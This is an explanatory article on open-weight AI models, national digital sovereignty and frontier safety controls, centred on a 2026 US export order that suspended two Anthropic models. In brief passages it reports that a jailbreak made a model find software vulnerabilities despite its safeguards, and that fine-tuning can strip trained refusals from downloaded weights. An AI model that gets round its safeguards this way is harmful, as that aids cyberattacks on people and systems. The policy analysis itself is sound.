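# Open-weight AI models, national sovereignty and frontier safety controls

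## What open-weight models are and which safety controls are at issue

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights and run or change the model on their own machines. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights and sell access over a network. Many governments are interested in open-weight models because they hope to use advanced AI without the continuing permission of a foreign company or its government. They often call this digital sovereignty, a disputed term for a state's claimed ability to decide for itself about the technology it relies on. Publishing the weights also worries people who work on AI safety, because a developer cannot take back a model after releasing it.

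### Weights, APIs and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out more or less random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the network text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated, estimates that this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

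All that spending produces a set of files. Anyone who has the files, code to run them and enough hardware has a working copy of the model. The hardware can be a serious obstacle. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which a machine must hold in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop or a phone.

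A customer of a closed model does not receive the model's files. The customer sends requests to the provider's servers, through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), and gets answers back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls what happens in between "a hidden procedure", which may involve several models and further processing before and after them. The provider can read each request, refuse it, replace the model with another version, or close the account. Someone who runs downloaded weights can see everything the model computes, including the probability it gives to each possible next word, and no provider monitors their requests.

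Moonshot's models show the difference because the company offers them both through its own API and as downloadable weights. Three days after launching Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It planned to publish the weights a week later, after which other organisations could host the model themselves. Moonshot also offered the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own apps and API first, and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files, on 5 November. More than a dozen companies now sell access to the model, according to *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking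 from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Many people therefore use open-weight models through an API too, but they can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A medical company might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a university might use texts in a language the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what the first training run did. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, generated with a stronger model. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, where they can inspect and refuse jobs.

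Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without asking for permission, which affects safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a habit of refusing requests for help with a bioweapon. Others are outside the weights, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of accounts. Fine-tuning can undo the trained refusals, and a person who hosts the model can leave out the filters.

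### Open-weight and open-source

In software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's code. An AI model has more parts than a program, and a developer can publish some and keep others. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a spectrum from closed models to open-source models, whose developers release the weights, training code and information about the training data. Open-weight models lie in between. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, as an example of a fully open model, which outsiders could in principle rebuild from scratch. It lists Meta's Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 and the models of the French company Mistral as open-weight. A government that downloads one of these can run and alter it but cannot reproduce the training or check what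 the developer put into the data.

The line between open-weight and open-source models is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has issued a definition of open-source AI that requires the weights, the code for running the model and "sufficiently detailed data information", though not necessarily the data. Critics think this is too lenient. Some developers also publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms restrain users much, citing the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

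Governments often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably, and usually say "open source". For example, the declaration of the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, which had 64 signatories, endorsed open-source AI for the public. The label can also have legal consequences. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that a model with an open-source licence may be exempt from some reporting and oversight duties under the EU's AI Act. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) avoids the confusion by defining a model as open-weight if people can download its trained parameters or run them locally. Under this definition, the term implies nothing about data, code or licence.

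### Training compute

Lawmakers who want to put duties on the most powerful models need some way to pick them out, ideally before anyone has tested them. The usual yardstick is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A rule of thumb gives it from two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backwards to find the corrections takes about four more operations.

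PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces the European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches the Commission's figure.

That model falls just short of the first European threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10²³ operations, plus the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign of a general-purpose model. It describes that amount of compute as typical for a model of one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Above 10²⁵ operations, duties for "systemic risk" apply and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines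 and Meta wont sign code of practice* explains. A model of 100 billion parameters trained on the same 17 trillion tokens would exceed this second threshold.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N in the formula should be the number of active parameters, which is 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The formula also leaves out the computation used in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers and is rewarded for the good ones. This omission may not be small for K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot describes as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". The European Commission's guidelines (2025) also allow computation to be estimated from the number of chips used, how long they ran and how fast.

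Compute also determines when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for it under European law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that.

### Who makes the leading models

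American companies make the strongest closed models. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

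Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in the October index, though Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 32. Tencent, InclusionAI, Xiaomi and Alibaba, all Chinese, are also near the top of the firm's ranking of large open-weight models. Developers elsewhere publish weights too, including Mistral in France and Reflection and Poolside in the United States. But Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and all open-weight. A government that wants a model near the frontier, the highest capability available at the time, therefore chooses mainly between two supplier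 states, the United States and China, and that choice largely coincides with the choice between closed and open-weight models.

### Three kinds of control

Proliferation controls limit who can obtain dangerous capabilities. They are meant to keep criminals and hostile states from getting a model that can break into computer networks or guide someone through making a pathogen. Governments can require export licences for weights or for the chips that train models, and can restrict which customers may use a hosted model. These controls depend on the companies that hold the weights to protect them from theft and check their customers, and on the supplier state to enforce its rules. Other supplier states must also cooperate, because a licence requirement in one country does not bind a developer in another who publishes an equally capable model.

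Staged release means opening access to a model in steps, with testing or defensive preparation in between. A developer might start with its own staff, then add government evaluators and selected companies, then sell API access, and publish the weights last, if at all. The aim is to find malfunctions and vulnerabilities while few people have the model, and to give defenders time, for instance to repair software that the model could attack. The developer must be willing to wait, and testers need enough access to find problems. Waiting achieves much less if a competitor releases an equivalent model in the meantime. Moonshot's delay between API access and weights resembles staged release, but such a delay improves safety only as far as people use it for testing and repair.

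International safety coordination covers agreements between governments on what to test for, which results should stop a release, and how to share news of incidents. It is meant to address the situation Özcan and colleagues describe, in which one company considers a model too dangerous to publish and another publishes its equivalent with minimal evaluation. The states that are home to frontier developers, currently at least the United States and China, have to take part. Adopting states, which use or build on other countries' models, are also involved because they host copies and may later develop and publish their own versions. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had signed the Paris declaration.

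### Irrevocable access and revocable models

Many of these controls depend on revocability, the ability of a developer or a government to withdraw, patch or restrict a model after people have begun to use it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) describes proposals that apply testing, audits and export controls to developers. Under one of them, a release that fell short of safety standards would be "blocked or reversed". The provider of a closed model can reverse a release and send a correction to every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update. Hosting sites can delete the files, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but copies on private disks remain. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes this as the lack of a "kill switch".

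That lack is the attraction for an adopting state. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need models that "cannot be withdrawn by vendor policy". It is discussing the United States, where emerging procurement standards call for "irrevocable government use rights", so even a country with its own AI companies can want this protection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly advises states that depend on foreign suppliers to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained and the capacity to run them, rather than count on a download site staying open to them.

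A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data or test a model thoroughly before publishing it, and neither safety measure requires control over the model afterwards. The difficulty is with measures that act after publication.

Both demands were at issue in June 2026, after the US government issued a directive restricting foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for all its customers on 12 June. The government later lifted the controls. Customers abroad had lost access through a decision they had no part in. The directive had also worked as an access control should, but it could not have cut off anyone who already had a copy of the weights.

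## How sovereignty became an argument for open weights

Governments claimed control over digital technology long before open-weight language models existed. In the 1990s, many enthusiasts expected the internet to escape territorial government. *Digital sovereignty* (Pohle and Thiel, 2020) traces how states came to claim authority over it, and concludes that the term is now used mainly in political argument and less to describe law or how institutions are organised. A government that invokes digital sovereignty is usually making a claim about who ought to be in charge, and no court can rule on whether that claim is correct. The paper also distinguishes claims made for states from those made for companies and individual users. These claims can conflict. For example, a law that forces companies to store data at home may give the state more control and its citizens less.

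### Rival meanings

*Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* connects the recent political debate with a series of new laws, including the EU's data protection regulation, which applied to companies outside EU territory, and China's Cybersecurity Law, which included rules on keeping data inside the country. Both governments used these laws to assert authority over foreign technology companies, but for very different purposes.

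Groups other than states also use the word "sovereignty". Couture and Toupin (2020), who came to the subject through activist "tech collectives", found in *What Does the Notion of “Sovereignty” Mean When Referring to the Digital?* that people generally use the term to assert some form of collective control over digital content or infrastructure, but disagree about which collective should have it. In a later dialogue, *Sovereign AI, the fragmented internet, data crawlers, and the opacity of consent*, they describe sovereignty as a boundary object, a concept that different communities share but use in their own ways. Couture, Toupin and Mayoral Baños (2024), in *Resisting and Claiming Digital Sovereignty*, review civil society and Indigenous groups that challenge the digital sovereignty of established states, some of them by running their own infrastructure. Any of these groups could use a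 model with public weights, just as a ministry could.

In *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi defines digital sovereignty more concretely as control over data, software, standards, services and infrastructure, including the ability to correct something that goes wrong. By this definition, a country can have a lot of sovereignty over one component and very little over another. For example, downloading a model gives it control over the software but not over the supply of chips that run it.

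### Chokepoints

Countries rely on each other for most things, and Floridi's definition does not explain why a government should fear relying on someone else's software. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman supplied an explanation in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for payments, data and trade tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

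A closed frontier model is a hub in this sense. Customers around the world send their requests to a few companies, and those companies must obey the supplier state's law. This exposes customers to surveillance as well as to being cut off. With Fable 5, Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. This monitoring is useful to a safety team, but it also means that an American company holds a month of questions from any foreign ministry that uses the model.

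*Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad, 2026) defines technological sovereignty as the ability to keep choice open. It contrasts frontier AI with writing, printing and email, which no single gatekeeper can easily take away. Publishing a model's weights brings it closer to printing in this respect, because many people can hold a working copy.

### Agency, access and ownership

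When governments began paying for language models of their own, fear of losing access to foreign ones was only one of several motives. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) surveyed projects in seven countries, including Japan, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Their sponsors most often said they wanted to protect national languages, and they also wanted models that reflected their own culture and politics. Taiwan's national academy had reason for concern after its trial model, asked for the date of National Day, gave China's, 1 October. Other motives were economic growth and a seat in negotiations over AI. Concern about losing access appeared in Japanese and Singaporean documents, and Australia's science agency wrote that the country might need its own models if foreign ones were "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way".

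Chavez found it counterintuitive that nearly all these projects were open, since a government seeking control might be expected to keep its model to itself. He suggests that openness suits their aims because a free model spreads the language and culture it was trained on, extends the sponsor's influence abroad, and gives local users a substitute if a foreign service disappears. Several projects also depended on other developers' open models. Taiwan's government, for instance, built its model by further training Meta's Llama.

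Others doubt that ownership is the right goal. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, advise most governments to secure access to the best foreign models and concentrate on using them widely. They estimate that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, and that only 32 countries have any data centres built for AI. They describe a trilemma in which no state can maximise all three of control over critical systems, access to frontier capability, and coherence among its regulatory, industrial, fiscal and diplomatic policies. A government that insists on domestic models gains control but may leave its hospitals and army with worse tools, which they also regard as a threat to sovereignty. They still want countries to have a fallback for critical services, and they recommend open-weight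 models for smaller systems adapted to national needs.

That paper appeared in January 2026, five months before the American order against Anthropic. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws on a workshop held five days after the order. The memo proposes "AI agency" as a more practical name for what governments want, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices that serve its national interests. It predicts that governments will pursue this much as the Tony Blair Institute advises, by arranging assured access to foreign models and building domestic capacity in case that access fails. But it treats assured access as less reliable, because many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. A country can try to deter a cut-off with leverage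 such as critical minerals, cheap energy or a large market, but it may be able to use that leverage only once before suppliers find alternatives.

Both accounts present open weights mainly as insurance, and neither predicts that a downloaded model will replace the best closed one for every purpose. According to the Stanford memo, much depends on which of a government's uses need frontier models and which need only "good enough" AI, a question many governments have not answered.

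### The argument step by step

The reasoning that leads from sovereignty to open weights can be written as six steps.

1. A country's public services, companies or armed forces depend on AI models that foreign companies run.
2. The company or its government can cut off the service, or use the threat of doing so to get something else.
3. A state should not leave important functions exposed to such a decision, even if protecting them costs money or means using a weaker model.
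4. A copy of a model's weights on domestic machines would survive the cut-off.
5. For most states, publication is the realistic way to get such a copy.
6. The independence gained is worth the risk of letting everyone else have the same model.

The first two steps are empirical. Dependence varies by country and sector, and it is easy to overstate. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), in which the French AI and Digital Council argues strongly for European autonomy, concedes in a footnote that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring significant productivity gains yet. The second step depends on whether a supplier state can cut others off and whether it is likely to. Two cases cited by the council show that it can. Adobe suspended services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under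 sanctions. But the council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of traditional services such as office software or cloud hosting is improbable.

The third step is a value judgement. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, wants Europe to preserve its "power to have power" in order to uphold social justice, environmental ambition and democratic rigour. Someone who cares more about getting the best tools at the lowest price could accept every fact in the argument and still reject this step. People who accept it can disagree about how much quality to give up.

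The fourth step is technical, and it is correct as far as the files themselves go. The fifth is weaker than it looks, because a state that wants protection from a cut-off needs its own copy of the weights, not a public release. It could train a closed model or license a private copy from a foreign company. Training near the frontier is beyond most states' means, and a private licence requires the company to agree and its government to permit the export. Public release avoids that negotiation, which is a large practical advantage. But a country that has saved a copy of one model will get the next one this way only if someone decides to publish it. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

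The sixth step mixes facts about how dangerous a model is with a judgement about who should bear the danger. If a published model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital may be in a country that had no say in the release. Advocates of sovereignty often leave this step out. According to the Stanford memo, cyberattacks, biosecurity and rogue AI agents have not been central to sovereignty debates in many middle powers and emerging economies, where governments worry more about dependence and market concentration.

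### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers related to dangerous hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software.

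On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running. Much of the European commentary describes only the cut-off of non-Americans that the order required.

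Previous American controls had dealt with chips and chipmaking tools. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. It also noted that someone had posted a jailbreak of Fable 5 on X two days before the order. Anthropic later gave a different origin in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying the government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that demonstrated an attack.

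Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It argued that if the whole industry had to recall products over narrow jailbreaks, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the finding down, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was proportionate.

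The European Commission responded on Sunday 14 June. Its spokesperson for tech sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised "serious cybersecurity concerns" but called them a shared challenge and said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission presented the episode as another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty and said existing EU laws on AI and cybersecurity could help it manage such risks on its own terms. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, was blunter: "We cannot rely on tools developed by foreign powers," according to ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*.

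On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that, while Anthropic negotiated, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with around 20 companies. It called the arrangement voluntary and said it had told the government which companies were taking part, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one.

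The partners were all based in the United States, but their overseas employees could also use the model, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI's limit depended on where an organisation was based, while the order to Anthropic depended on a person's nationality. A German engineer at an approved American company could use GPT-5.6 in Munich, but the order barred a German engineer at Anthropic's own office from using Fable 5. A German company could use neither model. OpenAI complied but objected to the process, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such restrictions should not become the long-term default, partly because they kept the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them".

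Access returned first to a set of US organisations, which the government approved to use Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still negotiating to extend Mythos 5 to more of its domestic and international partners. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later the administration also cleared GPT-5.6, following tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *Trump administration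 lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for such tests, but the agencies had not yet worked out its rules.

### Why a security measure helped the case for open weights

The administration justified the order on security grounds, but foreign customers lost access to the model whether or not it was right. There is also some evidence that foreigners were not the real target. Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad cite reporting that the nationality rule was a fast and legally available way to force a general pause. If so, that is hardly more reassuring for European users, who lost access partly because export law was the available tool.

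A security order is also harder to guard against than a commercial dispute. Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad point out that a large customer can threaten to leave a supplier that treats it badly, but that threat works less well when a government acts on security grounds. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and publicly disputed the government's reasons, yet it complied the same day. The French council warns that hosting data and computing in France would not prevent Washington from switching off an American service, though it might give the country some leverage in negotiations.

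Of the familiar remedies, only a copy of the model beyond the supplier's reach would have survived the order, so each successful withdrawal also gives users a reason to want such a copy. The controls showed that a government could remove a frontier model from the whole world within hours. Although people worried about misuse could take this as proof that the safety mechanism worked, the prevailing view abroad was that it proved the danger of dependence. The Stanford memo reports that the main international reaction concerned the American "kill switch", although the incident had also drawn attention to what the models could do. If some foreign governments now move their services to downloaded models, the next such order will affect fewer users.

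Anthropic's test results gave advocates of open weights another argument. Kimi K2.7, which comes from a company that publishes its models' weights, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, according to the Amazon report. For this capability, the order took a tool away from lawful customers but did not stop attackers from getting the same capability elsewhere. However, the government may have feared that the bypass would lead to more serious bypasses, and Kimi's result does not settle whether it would.

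The episode supports distrust of American services more than it supports open weights. An adopting state running Chinese or French weights on its own machines would have kept those models in June, but it would also have kept Anthropic's older models without doing anything. It would have lost access to the frontier either way. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so no downloaded model could have replaced it for a team defending a power grid. Open weights would have protected the state only under a longer or much broader order, which the US government has not issued.

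European experts also drew different lessons. In The Decoder's account, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and operate its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats. The Commission asked for sovereignty but did not say that it required published weights. The French council defended open models, partly because outsiders can audit them, but it also wanted Europe to build its own frontier research capacity. Published weights appeal most to governments that consider contracts like Röttger's unreliable and investment like Kutyniok's unaffordable, including many outside Europe.

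### Industrial policy and control at home

Sceptics see much of this as ordinary industrial policy under another name. Chavez had already warned in 2024 that governments were using industrial policy to become participants in the AI market, and advised the United States to work with its allies while keeping their sovereignty projects from becoming overly protectionist. The French council's note gives the sceptics some support, since it starts with the kill switch but goes on to recommend favouring European suppliers in public procurement, increasing demand from large European companies, and recruiting foreign developers from American technology firms. Few of these measures would have kept a service running on 13 June, though some might be good economics.

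The usual reply is that a fallback needs a domestic industry to support it, because somebody has to adapt, run and repair the downloaded model, and a country with no AI companies will struggle to find those people in an emergency. That is reasonable, but it does not justify buying local products regardless of quality. Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad favour more European capacity but reject buying European for its own sake, since a less capable or less secure system weakens sovereignty. They would judge a purchase by its capability, its resilience and the bargaining power it brings. The Centre for European Reform's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* criticises Brussels for concentrating on reducing risk and doing too little to promote Europe's technological strengths.

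These cases can be separated fairly well by asking what would still work if a foreign government ordered a cutoff. A domestic company running downloaded weights passes this test, at least for the model itself. It may not be passed by what Song and colleagues call "sovereignty as a service", in which technology firms sell local clouds and legal safeguards that can give the appearance of control while deepening dependence. If the model in the local data centre still needs an American company's permission to run, that company can still cut off the customer's access.

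A second group of critics worries about what governments will do with the control they gain. China's government has long invoked sovereignty to justify authority over its own internet. The French council argues that the American approach now closely resembles the Chinese one, because in both the state asserts control over AI. The cultural case for sovereign models raises the same concern. Singapore's developers complained of a "West Coast American bias" in foreign models, and Taiwan wanted an alternative to chatbots that Chinese law requires to follow "core socialist" values. These complaints are understandable, but someone has to decide what the national values are, and in a state programme that person may well be an official.

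Open weights give citizens some protection against government control of AI. A government that wanted to monitor what people asked a chatbot would find it easier with a closed service that logged every question than with a model anyone could download and retrain. Opposition parties, universities and minority-language groups can get copies of published weights, as ministries can. But a ministry could still train the same weights to give approved answers and require every school to use the resulting model on a monitored server. The foreign developer could not prevent this, because having the weights protects a government from interference by a supplier with ethical objections as well as by the US or Chinese government.

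Advocates of sovereignty make a similar accusation against the other side. The French council regards warnings of catastrophic risk as part of a long-standing strategy by large technology companies to keep the most advanced models, and the revenue from them, in a few hands. That motive is plausible for a company that sells closed models, as protectionism is for a ministry that wants domestic ones. But neither motive is evidence of whether a particular set of weights is dangerous to publish, or whether a country that downloads them can keep its services running.

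## How much independence downloaded weights give a state

A government that has downloaded a model's weights still needs the legal right to use them, chips to run them on, electricity, engineers, data for adapting the model and, before long, a newer model. A foreign supplier may control any of these, so holding the weights only partly protects the state from dependence on other countries.

| What the state needs | Effect of holding the weights | What it still depends on |
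|---|---|---|
| The weights | Removes the dependence | Its own care in storing them |
| Licence | Reduces it | The developer's consent for some commercial uses |
| Chips | Leaves it alone | A few manufacturers, mostly American |
| Power and data centres | Leaves it alone | Local electricity and buildings, or a foreign cloud company |
| Skilled staff | Leaves it alone and adds work | People who can run and repair the system |
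| Data for adaptation | Reduces it | Its own collection of good examples |
| Later versions | Leaves it alone | The developer's decision to publish again |

### The copy and its licence

A government that keeps a model on its own disks avoids the simplest kinds of exclusion. According to *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity*, companies that offer closed models may block internet addresses from whole countries, refuse credit cards, or restrict API calls. None of these affects a model on a hospital's own server. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma, who doubts much of what governments claim for open weights, accepts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that whoever has the file can copy it, run it and keep it forever.

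The licence still applies after the download. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under its own terms, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause about businesses that sell access to models as a service. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* (2026) calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A ministry running Kimi K3 for its own staff is probably outside the clause, but a state-owned telecoms company selling the model to hospitals might need Moonshot's consent. Without consent, the company would risk a lawsuit, but the service would keep running.

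Terms can also tighten between versions. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required large commercial users only to display the model's name. A government that uses an open-weight model through someone else's platform is also bound by the platform's terms. Databricks, an American data company, forbids its customers from using Moonshot's models or their output to train a competing general-purpose system, which could rule out using them to help build a national model.

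### Hosting Kimi K3

*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's own description of its model, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Most of the parameters belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model uses 16 of these groups for each token. Because different tokens use different experts, the machines running the model must hold all 2.8 trillion parameters in fast memory.

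The memory this takes depends on how precisely the files record each parameter. The H200, a common accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations) from the American company NVIDIA, has 141 gigabytes:

- At one byte per parameter, 2.8 terabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes ≈ 20 chips.
- At half a byte, 1.4 terabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes ≈ 10 chips.
- For the published files, 1.56 terabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes ≈ 11.1, so 12 chips.

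Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit parameters, which are half a byte each. The files are a little larger than that implies, probably because some parts of the model use more precise numbers.

Twelve chips would hold the weights and little else. A working service also needs memory for every conversation in progress, and H200s usually come eight to a machine. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its *Kimi K3* (2026) guide recommends two machines, or 16 chips, which leaves about 0.7 terabytes for conversations. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* specifies 32 H200s, and the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for a production service. NVIDIA's newer B300 chips have more memory, but vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says the model can "barely fit" in a machine with eight of them.

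Bulgaria's supercomputer Discoverer illustrates what this means for a small state. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* explains how to run an earlier and smaller Moonshot model on one machine with eight H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Kimi K3 does not fit on that machine and would need two of them to run at all, or eight to meet Moonshot's recommendation.

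Money is probably not the main obstacle. The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, which almost any government could afford. But a government that rents chips from a foreign cloud company can lose access to them as quickly as it can lose access to an API.

Buying the chips is safer, but there are few suppliers. At launch, vLLM supported Kimi K3 on chips from NVIDIA and AMD, both American companies. Sharma recalls that Washington capped the developing world's access to computing power in January 2025 and withdrew the rule by May. Under such a rule, machines already in a government's data centre keep working, and shortages come later, when chips fail or demand grows. A state that holds the weights therefore still depends on chip suppliers, but a chip embargo usually takes much longer to stop a service than an API shutdown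 does.

A smaller model makes all of this easier. DeepSeek has published models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Yotta Labs says that compressing Kimi K3 itself is less promising, because Moonshot already trained it for four-bit numbers. A small state can run a modest model entirely on its own machines, but a model nearer the frontier needs machines that are harder to obtain.

### Power, staff and data

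An eight-chip H200 machine draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. An ordinary commercial data centre can supply the roughly 80 kilowatts that eight of these machines need before cooling. Electricity becomes a national problem when a state wants to train a large model or serve millions of people. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates that the EU hosts only 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity.

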